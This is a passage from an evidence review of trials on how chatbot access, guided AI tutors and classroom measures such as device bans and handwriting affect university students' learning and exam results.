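Part of the first gain came from cheating. No student was allowed help on the test, but about 11% of those with AI access later admitted to using unauthorised help, compared with 1% of the others. ChatGPT was still open in a browser tab, which may have tempted them. Contractor and Reyes estimate that rule-breaking explains about a fifth of the gain. Leaving out the students who admitted it reduces the gain by more than that, from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. In the second session, supervisors saw no violations and no student admitted any, so cheating is less likely to have inflated that test's estimate of learning, though the estimate is less precise.

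### Students who asked for explanations and students who asked for essays

A third of the Middlebury students with access never used the ChatGPT account. A research assistant read the other students' conversations and classified each student's use as augmentation, substitution or both. The table shows how many standard deviations each group was above or below the students without AI.

| Use of ChatGPT | Students | First test | Test a week later | Essay written with AI | Unaided essay a week later |
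|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 46 | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Both | 20 | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Substitution | 7 | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

The students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in by far the best essays but showed no advantage on a test a week later. We would expect this if performance can improve without learning. However, there were only seven of these students, and the effect on their test results could plausibly be anything from a loss of one standard deviation to a gain of half a standard deviation.

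These students also chose how to use the chatbot. They knew more to begin with, scoring 43% on a test before the session compared with 27% for the augmentation group. The labels are uncertain too. When a language model sorted the same conversations, it put 18 students in the substitution group. The lottery supports the claim that access helped on average at Middlebury, but the evidence that the gain lasted for one kind of user and faded for another is much weaker.

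### Better practice, lower exam scores

*Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* (Li, Liu and Ye, 2026) found that ChatGPT lowered exam scores in a trial with 583 students in 12 analytics courses at Chinese universities. According to *The Answer Machine*, a review of the trial, students with ordinary ChatGPT scored 7.14 points higher on practice problems than students with a search engine. But they scored 4.18 points lower on a paper exam without any tools, where the problems matched the practice problems in topic and difficulty. The gap was larger, at 7.7 points, on multiple-choice questions.

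Students who spent longer practising with ordinary ChatGPT did no better in the exam. That fits the idea that they were reading solutions instead of working them out, although students who took longer may also have been weaker. A third group, which used a version of ChatGPT that withheld final answers, outscored both other groups.

The best-known trial of this kind studied pupils at a Turkish high school rather than university students. Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly 1,000 pupils mathematics practice under three conditions. One group had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only the textbook and their notes. The practice sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum.

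During practice, the GPT Base group did 48% better than the pupils without AI. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the group then did 17% worse in an exam taken without AI. The 17% is relative to the other group's average, which was low. Contractor and Reyes convert the loss to 0.19 standard deviations, which is about five marks out of 100.

The GPT Tutor group scored almost the same in the exam as pupils without AI (a difference of −0.01 SD). Both versions ran on GPT-4, so the restrictions account for the gap between the two groups' scores. They removed the harm, but the pupils learned no more than they would have from a textbook and notes. Ansari points out that the exam came in the same session as the practice, so the trial doesn't show how much any group remembered later.

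Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch*, also found a loss on a much later test. The 85 students took a surprise test 45 days after studying with or without ChatGPT. Those who had used it answered 57.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.5% for the others. Because the test was a surprise, it measured what students remembered without revision. Students in an ordinary course know the exam date and could make up some of an 11-point gap by revising, if they noticed it.

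### Trials that found little or no difference

Contractor and Reyes also summarise 14 trials by other researchers, all with an unaided test. At the University of Nottingham, 572 students took a short lesson in Esperanto, a language almost none of them would have known, and then practised for about 20 minutes. Students with unrestricted ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions than those who could only browse the web, and their exam scores were almost the same (0.04 SD higher). The ChatGPT users who copied and pasted most scored below the average of the students without AI.

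At the Technical University of Munich, students in an introductory programming course spent 90 minutes on a Java exercise. Those given ChatGPT did better on the exercise, but they had learned no more than the others when tested under supervision afterwards (a difference of −0.01 SD). The researchers analysed only 275 of the 452 students originally assigned, and losing so many could have made the groups less alike.

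These trials each lasted a single session. *Allowing Generative AI in Class* (Rojas, Rong and Bloomfield, 2025) followed two sections of an economics course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst for a whole semester. The 29 students in one section could use AI if they disclosed it, and were trained to use it well. The 28 in the other could not use it, and received similar advice about studying without AI. The same professor taught both sections. The two sections' scores on supervised paper exams did not differ detectably.

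UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn’t. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* describes a trial with only one class on each side. A trial of this size would probably miss any effect smaller than about 0.75 standard deviations, which is larger than nearly all the effects in this section. The researchers did not randomly assign the classes. They gave AI to the afternoon section because afternoon classes usually do slightly worse, so the equal scores could hide a small gain. Students in the AI section said they had spent less time on homework and exam preparation. If their reports are accurate, they reached the same result with less work.

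*Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning* describes two small trials at Komazawa University in Tokyo that had different results. Students did a task with or without Google's chatbot, then did a similar task unaided 14 days later. In the first trial, 50 students wrote essays. On the later essay, those who had used the chatbot averaged 6.50 and the others 6.23, a difference that could plausibly be anything from 1.1 points lower to 1.6 points higher. In the second trial, 65 students wrote references, which have to follow strict rules. On the later task, those who had used the chatbot averaged 5.98 and the others 7.54, a difference of 1.3 standard deviations.

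The paper suggests that strict rules made the reference task more of a burden, so students left it to the chatbot. Even a loss of that size may not worry every teacher. Software has been able to format references for years, so many would count bibliography punctuation among the incidental skills that Narayanan thinks universities need not protect. An equally large loss in essay writing would be far more serious, but the essay trial is too small to rule out a moderate loss.

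### A trial that students brought to a halt

*Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes* (Benedek and Sziklai, 2025) describes an attempt to run a trial with real grades at Corvinus University of Budapest. Benedek and Sziklai teach operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and logistics, to 100–120 business students each spring. They had allowed AI in open-book exams until one student gave a chatbot the program that generated everyone's exam sheets and handed in answers to other students' questions along with his own.

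In spring 2025 Benedek and Sziklai divided each seminar group at random. Half the students could use AI in class and in exams, and the other half took their tests on computers without internet access. All of them would also take a short paper test without AI, and Benedek and Sziklai predicted that the offline group would do better on it. To keep the grades fair, students in the group with the lower average on a test received extra points to close the gap.

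Many students still thought the arrangement was unfair. Scholarships and free tuition depended on grades, and students in the AI group could spend the hours they saved on other courses. "No amount of bonus points can make up for the extra hours," one student told the news site Telex. About a dozen students went to the media, and one complained to the state secretary for higher education, who objected to the trial. A week before the exam period, the university merged the groups and let everyone use AI in the final exam.

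The paper test went ahead, with 50 true-or-false questions. The AI group averaged 30.1 correct answers and the offline group 27.7, the reverse of the prediction. A student who knows *k* answers and guesses the rest will get on average

*k* + (50 − *k*)/2

correct. By that formula, the AI group knew about ten answers and the offline group about five. Both are dismal results after a semester.

The merger makes the comparison between the groups nearly useless. Students do most of their studying in the exam period, and by then those in the offline group had learned that they could use AI in the final after all. They may have reduced their effort more than students in the other group did.

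Benedek and Sziklai still conclude that uncontrolled AI use lowered students' knowledge substantially, probably by 20 to 40 percentage points compared with earlier years. The trial doesn't support that figure. Earlier classes took different exams, and the paper test was worth only 10 of the course's 100 points, so students had little reason to prepare for it. Benedek and Sziklai also point out that the offline group's scores on the paper test matched its other test scores more closely than the AI group's did. But the AI group had taken those other tests with AI, so its scores on them would have been a poor guide to unaided knowledge in any case.

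The researchers' practical lessons are more useful. They regret not telling students about the trial before registration and not offering a way to opt out, such as an oral exam. They also suggest that the groups swap halfway through the semester, although students would object if one half of the course were harder.

### The results side by side

Where a trial had more than two groups, the number of students below includes every group. A plus sign means students with chatbot access did better on the unaided test.

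| Trial | Students | Task and length of access | Delay before the test | Effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | 210 | New topic and essay, 35 minutes | None | +0.28 SD |
| The same students | 205 | The same | One week | +0.21 SD |
| Nottingham | 572 | Esperanto, one session | After practice | +0.04 SD |
| Munich | 275 | Java exercise, 90 minutes | After the exercise | −0.01 SD |
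| Li, Liu and Ye | 583 | Analytics, about 13 problems each | After practice | −4.18 points |
| Barcaui | 85 | Study task | 45 days | −11 percentage points |
| Komazawa, essays | 50 | One learning activity | 14 days | Close to zero |
| Komazawa, references | 65 | One learning activity | 14 days | −1.30 SD |
| Rojas and colleagues | 57 | Economics course, one semester | Course exams | None detected |
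| Benedek and Sziklai | 95 | Operations research, one semester | End of semester | +2.4 answers out of 50, after the merger |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base (school) | 839 | Mathematics practice sessions | Same session | −0.19 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor (school) | 839 | The same | Same session | −0.01 SD |

Contractor and Reyes pool the 14 trials they collected and get an average gain of 0.19 SD, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29. This is a poor estimate of what a university would gain by allowing ordinary chatbots, because it mixes free access with restricted tutors, and university students with schoolchildren as young as ten. It also leaves out the losses that Li, Liu and Ye, Barcaui and the Komazawa researchers found.

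### Why the results differ

The results probably differ partly because the tasks did. Middlebury students had to understand something new, which a clear explanation could help them do. Students in the Turkish and Chinese trials had to practise solving problems, and a worked solution removes that practice. This pattern does not always hold, though. Contractor and Reyes list two small trials in which German students learned Python. ChatGPT users later scored 0.25 and 0.42 SD higher, whereas the Munich programmers had gained nothing. Either gain could be due to chance.

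How students use the chatbot also matters, and depends partly on the task. The best evidence comes from the Turkish trial, which assigned two versions of the chatbot to classes by lottery. In most other comparisons, students chose for themselves how to use the chatbot. In one study that Contractor and Reyes cite, people who asked a chatbot for hints later scored 0.29 SD higher on unaided problems than people who asked it for answers. But the people who asked for hints may already have been keener to learn.

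Incentives affect that choice. The Middlebury students earned lottery tickets for correct test answers as well as for a good essay, so they had a reason to understand what they submitted. With ordinary homework, the mark depends only on what the student hands in. Benedek and Sziklai think incentives are the most likely reason experiments have produced different results, and that trials with real grades are more realistic. They may be right, but their own trial can't confirm it, and regular exams did not stop most AI users in the Chinese county from rushing their homework.

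The delay before the test does not fully explain why the results differ. The Turkish pupils did worse in the same session, and the Middlebury students were still slightly ahead after a week, whereas if chatbots mainly harmed long-term memory, losses should appear only in later tests. Barcaui's students did worse after 45 days, which fits the idea that gains fade, but they also did a different task, and no trial here tested the same students early and then again after so long a delay.

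The comparison groups also differed. In the Middlebury and Nottingham trials and the one by Li, Liu and Ye, students without a chatbot could search the web, while those in the Turkish trial had only a textbook and notes. This difference can't explain why the Middlebury trial found a gain and the Turkish trial a loss, because a chatbot ought to look better against a weaker alternative. But it makes the Turkish comparison less relevant to a university ban, since a university that forbids chatbots will still let students search the web.

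Then there is study time. The Middlebury session gave students little else to do, so they used nearly all of their 35 minutes with or without AI. At home they can stop when the assignment is finished. Without AI, the Middlebury students' test scores rose by 1.02 SD in the session, and access added 0.28, so each minute with access produced about 27% more learning. In the Chinese county, pupils who took up chatbots cut their homework time from 64 to 45 minutes. If the Middlebury students did the same, and learning were proportional to time, they would learn

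1.27 × 45/64 ≈ 0.89

times as much as before, a loss of about 11%. The two groups are very different and the proportion is a rough assumption, but the sum shows how a chatbot could help students in every minute they study and still leave them knowing less. Contractor and Reyes themselves caution that their result doesn't mean widespread AI use will raise learning overall.

Most of these trials also used older chatbots, such as GPT-4o at Middlebury and GPT-4 in Turkey. Newer chatbots should give better explanations, but they are also better at doing the whole assignment, so they could either help or harm learning.

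### From a laboratory ban to a campus rule

Almost all students obey a ban in the laboratory. At Middlebury, only 1% of those without permission said they had used AI while studying. Outside the laboratory, roughly half of the people subject to a ban seem to ignore it, judging by the Purdue programmers and the master's applicants. Incomplete compliance shrinks the effect of a ban, as the earlier calculation showed, and we can estimate roughly how much from the trials.

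If free chatbot use lowers a class's scores by 0.19 SD on average, as it did for the Turkish pupils, a ban that everyone obeyed would prevent the whole loss, which is nearly two marks on an exam with an SD of 10. If only half the students obeyed, and they were typical of the class, the ban would raise the class average by less than one mark. Likewise, where access raises scores by 0.21 SD, a ban that half the students obeyed would lower the class average by about 0.1 SD.

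Students who are offered a chatbot may not use it. *The GPT Surprise* (2024) describes an online programming class in which researchers gave 3,581 randomly chosen students access to GPT-4 and told them by email, while 2,250 others got no such access. Only 14% of the first group used it before the midterm exam. The study reports higher exam scores among those who did, and lower engagement with the course among the students offered it. With so few users, even a gain of 0.4 SD per user would raise the group's average by only about 0.06 SD. The exam was also optional, and fewer than half of the students took it. If access changed who took it, that could affect the results.

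Laboratory trials also control what students do instead of using a chatbot. The Middlebury students without AI spent half an hour with the reading and a blank page for their essay. Such a trial can't show whether a ban would lead some students to do less work outside the laboratory.

Short trials could also understate the effect of a ban. Skipping one practice session may have little effect, but the effects of skipping every problem sheet for a term could build up, as they seem to have done among the Chinese pupils. Only the Massachusetts and Budapest trials lasted a whole semester, and neither gives a usable estimate.

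Students' expectations make a campus ban harder to enforce. At the end of the Middlebury trial, students who had gone without AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the measured gain of 3.9. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0. A student who believes a ban will lower their score by 25 points has a strong reason to break it, and to resent exempt classmates, as the students in Budapest did.

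## Trials of guided chatbot use as an alternative to a ban

Guiding how students use a chatbot can raise their scores on tests they take without one. Three university trials published since December 2025 found such gains, but a fourth, at the University of Maryland, found a large fall in course grades. Only one of the four had a comparison group with no chatbot, so they are better evidence on whether guided use beats ordinary use than on whether it beats a ban.

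### Three emails before an econometrics exam

In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) tested encouragement and guidance separately at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile. Gallegos built a ChatGPT-based assistant for the compulsory econometrics course, using ten semesters of lecture notes, problem sets, exams and solutions. University rules prohibited withholding the assistant from anyone, so Gallegos randomized only which emails students received.

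Before the midterm, a third of the students got three emails encouraging them to try the assistant, with a sample question and a short video. The share who used it rose from 51% to 62%, and the average number of uses from 1.8 to 3.0. Midterm grades were 0.05 SD higher, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Gallegos held a new lottery before the final exam, and this time half the students got three emails about how to study with the assistant. Each contained a prompt to paste into the chat:

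- The first told the assistant to act as a tutor, keep back the final answer, ask diagnostic questions and have the student complete each next step.
- The second asked for five exam-style questions without solutions, then corrections and a similar question to try again.
- The third asked the assistant to solve an exercise, list two mistakes a student might make and point out which part of its own answer could be wrong.

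These students scored 0.22 SD higher on the final exam (plausible range 0.02 to 0.41), and their pass rate was 77%, compared with 65%. The business students' exam had both open and multiple-choice questions, and their gain came from the open ones. Students took the exam on paper with instructors present at the start, so the scores very likely reflect unaided work.

Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than adoption. That may be right, but the difference between 0.05 and 0.22 SD is small enough to be due to chance. The final also mattered more to students, who had to pass the course to enter the master's stage of their degree.

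The emails may also have helped by giving some students hints about what to revise. They came from the course coordinators a day or two before the exam, and their prompts named topics including the Gauss–Markov assumptions and the probit and logit models. However, 35% of the students in the comparison group also saw the guidance, mostly because classmates shared it or they received the emails anyway. This probably made the measured effect smaller.

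Gallegos also suggests that guiding students' chatbot use may do more good than restricting access. The trial can't test that, because no group was barred from using chatbots. In the comparison group, 95% of students said they studied with a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini.

### Tools that teachers designed for their own classes

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which teachers decided what the guidance should be. It ran from spring 2025 to spring 2026 in 55 classes with 7,200 students, mainly in applied subjects such as statistics, data analytics and forecasting. Each teacher first wrote a proposal, which had to go beyond allowing ChatGPT on homework. A homework assistant built from the assignment and the course materials qualified, for example. A lottery among similar classes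 then decided which teachers would start at once and which would wait a term.

The teachers came up with 33 types of tool. The table shows how many of the 30 classes that used them had at least one tool for each purpose.

| Purpose | Classes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one's way around the course | 25 | An assistant that explains concepts, deadlines and course rules |
| Socratic coaching | 19 | A partner for debugging Python that explains errors but doesn't write graded code |
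| Practice and exam preparation | 18 | A generator of practice problems that shows worked answers on request |
| Role-play | 8 | A sceptical investment analyst who challenges students' models |
| Simulation | 8 | A negotiation game between AI agents, some of them built by students |
| Reflection | 6 | A mentor that links the course to a student's career plans |
| AI literacy | 5 | A hunt for errors in the chatbot's work |

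Li and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare classes that had the tools with classes still waiting for them, using each class's exam scores from earlier years as its baseline. The tools raised class averages by 0.26 SD (plausible range 0.02 to 0.51). The estimate from individual students' scores was 0.32 SD. The lower estimate is safer because class averages include every student, whereas the individual data omit students in the AI classes who did not agree to share their scores. If those students did worse than the rest, omitting them would inflate the estimate.

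The learning results cover 4,768 students in 44 class-terms (a class-term is one class in one term). The researchers excluded another ten class-terms, with 869 students, because students could have used AI on the tests. They kept only classes with supervised, in-person exams, most on paper and the rest on tightly restricted computers, and did not accept a syllabus rule against AI as sufficient. The exclusion is sensible, but it removed nearly a fifth of the otherwise usable class-terms, and the researchers had not preregistered it because they had not anticipated the problem.

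There are other reasons to expect a smaller gain elsewhere. The teachers volunteered, so they were probably keener on AI than most, and they knew whether their class had the tools. Some of the tools produced practice questions modelled on the exam, and one student liked getting problems "close to the ones I could expect on the exam." More practice of that kind might have helped even without a chatbot. The trial was too small to show which tools, such as a Socratic coach or a sceptical analyst, worked best.

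### A tutor from the start or after ten minutes

The trial with a true no-chatbot group took place in a laboratory at the Technical University of Berlin. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 students 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. One group had only the text, another also had an AI tutor throughout, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes of reading. The tutor ran on GPT-4 and looked up relevant passages in the text before answering. Students could ask it whatever they liked, so the only restriction on using it was the third group's delay.

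Everyone then took a 25-question test without the text or the tutor, and earned €0.25 for each correct answer. Students with the tutor from the start scored 0.34 SD higher than those with only the text. Those who had to wait for the tutor scored 0.13 SD higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers had predicted the opposite order, expecting students with immediate access to rely on the tutor too soon and read too little. These students read for 5.7 minutes on average before asking anything, then asked more questions as the session went on. Students in the delayed group read for 11.2 minutes and sent a burst of questions as soon as they could. Fischer and colleagues think questions had piled up while the delayed group waited, and that it works better to clear up confusion as it arises.

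This evidence doesn't fully support the title's claim about reading effort. The researchers timed reading only up to the first question, so we don't know how long students with the tutor read in total. The group without the tutor had nothing to do but read for 25 minutes. Students with immediate access asked roughly six questions each, which left time to go back to the text, but they may still have read less than the others.

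The advantage of immediate access over delayed access, 0.21 SD, also fell just short of statistical significance. It is still a reason to be wary of designing guidance by intuition, because students in all three groups thought it best to read for 15 to 17 minutes before turning to a tutor, and the group that came closest to doing so gained little. A teacher could instead require a first attempt at each problem, which would let fast readers move on and give slow ones more time, but this trial did not test that.

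The gain was clearer among students who said they rarely procrastinated than among those who said they often did, although the groups were small. If that difference is real, the benefit could shrink at home, where no researcher enforces the study period.

### Lower grades at the University of Maryland

The University of Maryland developed its own study assistant, and its provost asked for a trial before opening it to all 40,000 students (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). In autumn 2025, a lottery gave the assistant to 15 of 30 instructors, in subjects from English to biology. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and answered from materials that the instructor selected. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 2,379 students.

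Where instructors taught sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower in the sections with the assistant. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, a difference that was not significant at the 5% level. Recorded participation in online activities, such as quizzes, discussions and submitting assignments, was 0.90 SD lower in the same-course comparison. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

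Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant displaced other ways of learning, such as spending time on the course site and asking the instructor questions. Students who used the assistant were more likely to report asking instructors fewer questions about the content. Nearly three-quarters of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions. Only 11% were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

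However, only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session, Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*. If the whole effect came from those users, each would have had to lose about

0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD

on average, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. That is not believable for a tool that many of them opened once. Bartanen, an education professor, argues that such large effects with so little use lack face validity.

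According to the University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, results were lower even for students who had access to the assistant but never used it, so something other than conversations with it must explain much of the difference. Instructors may have answered fewer questions or set fewer online activities because they could rely on the assistant. With only 15 instructors in each group, the lottery could also have put more strict markers, or more instructors who run their courses largely online, in one group.

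A course grade is not an unaided test, either, and the fall might partly reflect missing submissions.

The trial also involved little guidance. Instructors could switch the assistant from answering directly to a tutor mode that leads students towards the answer, but only two had it in that mode at the end of term. The trial is a reason not to give students a course chatbot without guidance, but it is weak evidence against the more carefully designed tools in the 19-university trial, where attendance, homework completion and similar measures of engagement did not detectably change. *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* reports that in the small Massachusetts economics trial, the section taught how to use AI took part more in class.

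In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, Palmer (2026) reported that the provost, Jennifer King Rice, who co-wrote the paper, said the university did not have "clear findings from the study". The university is still holding off on a wider release.

### Guided use compared with a ban

| Trial | Guidance | Comparison group | Unaided test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos, midterm | Encouragement to use a course assistant | Same assistant, no emails | Very likely | +0.05 SD |
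| Gallegos, final | Prompts for tutoring, practice and checking | Same assistant, no guidance emails | Very likely | +0.22 SD |
| Li and colleagues | Tools designed by each teacher | Ordinary AI use | Yes | +0.26 SD |
| Fischer and colleagues | Textbook tutor from the start | No chatbot | Yes | +0.34 SD |
| Fischer and colleagues | The same tutor after ten minutes | No chatbot | Yes | +0.13 SD |
| Liu and colleagues | Course assistant, mostly giving direct answers | Ordinary AI use | No, course grades | −0.37 SD |

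Direct comparisons with having no chatbot favour guided use or show no difference. The Berlin trial is one such comparison. In two others, the Turkish pupils whose AI tutor gave hints did as well as those without AI, and the Chinese analytics students whose chatbot withheld final answers did better than those with a search engine. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), from Harvard, reports that a purpose-built tutor outperformed a well-taught class, but it compares the tutor with other teaching, not with a ban. All of these trials tested short periods of study.

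For a whole term, the best available evidence is indirect. Let *g* be the gain from guided use over ordinary use, *h* the loss from ordinary use compared with no chatbots, and *c* the share of students who obey a ban. If those who obey are typical of the class, a ban gains *c* × *h*, so guided use is better when

*g* > *c* × *h*

If *g* is 0.26 SD, as in the 19 universities, and half the students obey a ban, then a ban and guided use are equally good when ordinary use lowers results by 0.52 SD. If ordinary use lowers them by 0.19 SD, as it did in the Turkish school, a ban gains about 0.10 SD and guided use is clearly better. If it lowers them by 0.84 SD, the fall in mathematics in the Chinese county, a ban gains 0.42 SD and is the better policy. If ordinary use helps students, as it did at Middlebury, a ban does harm and guided use is much better.

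These figures come from very different students, so the calculation shows only what the choice depends on. It also assumes that a teacher can match the gain achieved by volunteers who had a research team's support. A teacher who does no more than most of the Maryland instructors did cannot count on any gain.

Teachers can combine a ban with guided use. For example, a programming course could forbid ordinary chatbots for graded assignments and provide a chatbot tutor that explains errors without writing the code. Students could still paste the assignment into ChatGPT at home, but they would have a permitted source of help late at night. None of these trials tested this combination.

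### Why guided use needs supervised tests

Teachers can't judge an AI tutor by the homework students do with it, and students' approval isn't a reliable guide either. In the 19-university survey, students who said the AI tools had improved the course outnumbered those who said the tools had made it worse by 16 to 1, but only 41% replied, and scores on the universities' own course evaluations did not rise.

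Even a separate test can mislead if students take it unsupervised. If a chatbot tutor taught nothing, but a quarter of the class used it during an online quiz and each gained 1 standard deviation, the class average would rise by 0.25 standard deviations. That is almost exactly the gain that Li and colleagues found in supervised exams. Without supervision, nobody could tell whether such a gain came from learning or from using the tutor during the quiz.

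Even in a laboratory trial in Berlin, where staff checked that every student had closed the tutor and the text before the test, two students kept a window open. The researchers excluded their results. A course that relies on guided use therefore still needs some supervised assessment, though a short paper test every few weeks might be enough to show whether the tutor is helping students learn.

### What guidance costs teachers

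The teachers in the 19-university trial had far more help than most would get. The research team held video meetings every two months and two in-person workshops, supplied sample chatbot instructions, and developed a platform with Google on which teachers could set up their tools. One teacher in the AI group still never launched a tool, because the chatbot's answers weren't accurate enough and there was no time to improve them. In interviews, nine of 25 teachers described technical trouble or repeated adjustments. One had changed the instructions several times, but the chatbot "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions." The paper doesn't report how many hours the work took, so it is hard to say whether the same effort spent on extra problem classes would have achieved more.

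Teachers may recover some of that time. One teacher noticed fewer emails about course logistics and fewer visits to office hours. Another was unsure whether this was good or bad, since it also meant less contact with students. These reports lend some support to teachers' fears about office hours, but they are only a few people's impressions.

Teachers also have to get students to use the tool. The University of Maryland had already found in a handful of pilot classes that students did not always respond to its chatbot as much as it had hoped. A teacher in the 19-university trial said students ignored the tool unless it earned them bonus points or was required for the class. In an Arizona school district described by Barshay, where teachers assigned the problems, half of 6,000 middle-school pupils did at least two a week with an AI mathematics tutor. Requiring use takes more planning, because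 the teacher has to fit the tool into the weekly work and provide an alternative for students who object.

Gallegos's three emails were the guidance that took the least work to provide in these trials. A lecturer who has no time to build an assistant could send similar prompts for students to use in any chatbot, but Gallegos tested the emails only with an assistant that already drew on ten semesters of course materials.

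## Handwriting, device-free classes, in-class work and oral exams put to the test

A teacher can keep chatbots out of part of a course by changing how students take notes, spend class time or sit exams. Most of the evidence on these changes predates ChatGPT or doesn't concern it. Students learn somewhat more in classes without laptops, and more still when they solve problems in class or take regular quizzes. The evidence for handwriting is weaker. Oral exams are a good way to find out whether students understand what they handed in, but there is little evidence that they improve learning.

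Few of these changes both secure the grade and help students learn.

| Change | Does it secure a grade? | Evidence on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten notes | No | Average gain between 0 and 0.25 SD |
| Handwritten exams | Yes, under supervision | Studies of marks, not learning |
| Device-free classes | Only for work done in class | Gain of 0.18 SD in the main trial |
| Problem-solving in class | Only if the teacher grades it there | Average gain of 0.47 SD over lectures |
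| Frequent quizzes | Yes, under supervision | Average gain of 0.50 SD |
| Oral exams | Mostly, if face to face | No clear change in one course |

### Handwritten notes

Much of the enthusiasm for handwriting goes back to a 2014 study by Pam Mueller and Daniel Oppenheimer, in which 67 Princeton students took notes on a recorded lecture by hand or on a laptop. Those who wrote by hand did better on conceptual questions. The typists had copied more of the lecture word for word, and Mueller and Oppenheimer thought this meant they had processed it less deeply. Toronto's law faculty makes a similar argument for its laptop-free classes.

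Heather Urry and colleagues later repeated the study with 145 students at Tufts University, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Don't Ditch the Laptop Just Yet*. The typists again wrote more and copied more of the lecturer's words, but the two groups' quiz scores did not differ significantly. In both studies, students took the quiz without looking at their notes first, which is not how most people revise.

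*Typed Versus Handwritten Lecture Notes and College Student Achievement* (Flanigan, Wheeler and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 24 studies with 3,005 students. Students who wrote by hand scored 0.25 standard deviations (SD) higher on average than those who typed, and 0.42 SD higher where the researchers gave them time to review their notes. But four earlier meta-analyses had mixed results. One also found an advantage of 0.25 SD, another found 0.14 SD, and the other two found almost none. The one that found 0.14 SD also found that the advantage disappeared once students had reviewed their notes, the opposite of the 2024 result.

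Flanigan and colleagues calculate that in a typical course 9.5% of students who write their notes by hand would earn an A, compared with 6.0% of those who type. This assumes that an advantage measured after a single lecture carries over to a whole course.

None of these studies covered handwritten coursework. A student can have a chatbot write an essay and then copy it out by hand. Handwriting prevents chatbot use only when someone is watching, and a supervised student could just as well type on a locked-down computer.

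### Marks for handwritten exams

Messy handwriting can also lower the mark. *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) reviewed experiments in which markers graded neat and messy versions of the same text. For college-level writing, the messy version scored 0.39 SD lower, or about four marks on an exam with an SD of 10. This estimate comes from only four studies, all from 1968 to 1979, and the true loss could plausibly range from almost nothing to 0.75 SD.

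Typed answers have a disadvantage too. When researchers typed out handwritten essays with all their errors, markers scored the typed copies 0.48 SD lower than the originals. Most of those essays came from schools. Lestari (2024), in *Does typing or handwriting exam responses make any difference?*, suggests that errors may stand out more in type, that typed essays may look shorter and that markers may expect them to be more polished. One study in Lestari's review found that the bias against typed copies was largest when the original handwriting was poor, perhaps because poor handwriting hides spelling mistakes. This seems to conflict with the penalty for messy writing, so a teacher can't safely predict who will gain.

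Studies that compare students' own performance on typed and handwritten essays have mixed results. Of those that Lestari groups by result, five found higher scores for typed essays, eight for handwritten ones and ten found no meaningful difference. The evidence on marking consistency is clearer. In one study, two markers gave exactly the same score to 76% of typed essays and 64% of handwritten ones.

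A supervised paper exam therefore protects the grade from chatbots but makes the marking somewhat less consistent. A mixed exam, where most students write by hand and a few type because of a disability, may be the least fair arrangement. The students who type can write faster, but they may get lower marks for the same text. Having everyone type avoids both problems but requires the university to provide locked-down computers.

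### Classes without laptops

The best trial of a device ban took place at the US Military Academy at West Point in 2015. Carter, Greenberg and Walker (2017), in *The impact of computer usage on academic performance*, randomly assigned sections of a compulsory economics course to three groups. Students in the first could not use laptops or tablets, those in the second could use them freely, and those in the third could use only a tablet lying flat on the desk, where the teacher could see the screen. The sample was 726 students in 50 classrooms. Each teacher taught at least one section without devices and one with them.

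All the students took the same final exam. The researchers counted only the computer-marked questions, because some teachers had been generous with essays by students close to failing. *Should Professors Ban Laptops?*, the researchers' own account in Education Next, reports average scores of 72.9% in the device-free sections, 71.4% in the tablet sections and 70.5% where students could use any device. After adjustment for teacher, class hour and students' backgrounds, free use lowered scores by 0.18 SD and tablet use by 0.17 SD.

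About 80% of students used a laptop or tablet in the unrestricted sections, but only about 40% used a tablet in the tablet sections. If devices harmed only the students who used them, each user would have lost about 0.18 / 0.8 ≈ 0.23 SD in the unrestricted sections and 0.17 / 0.4 ≈ 0.43 SD in the tablet sections. The loss per user would then be nearly twice as large in the tablet sections, which is puzzling because teachers could see the tablets. The tablets may also have distracted neighbours, or teachers may have taught differently in those sections. Chance is the simplest explanation, since the trial was too small to tell the two effects apart.

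West Point was also unusual in that classes had about 15 students, phones were already forbidden, and class rank helped decide each graduate's first military posting. The researchers think laptops could do more harm in an ordinary lecture hall, where students have more freedom to stop paying attention. They could not tell whether the loss came from distraction, worse notes or something else.

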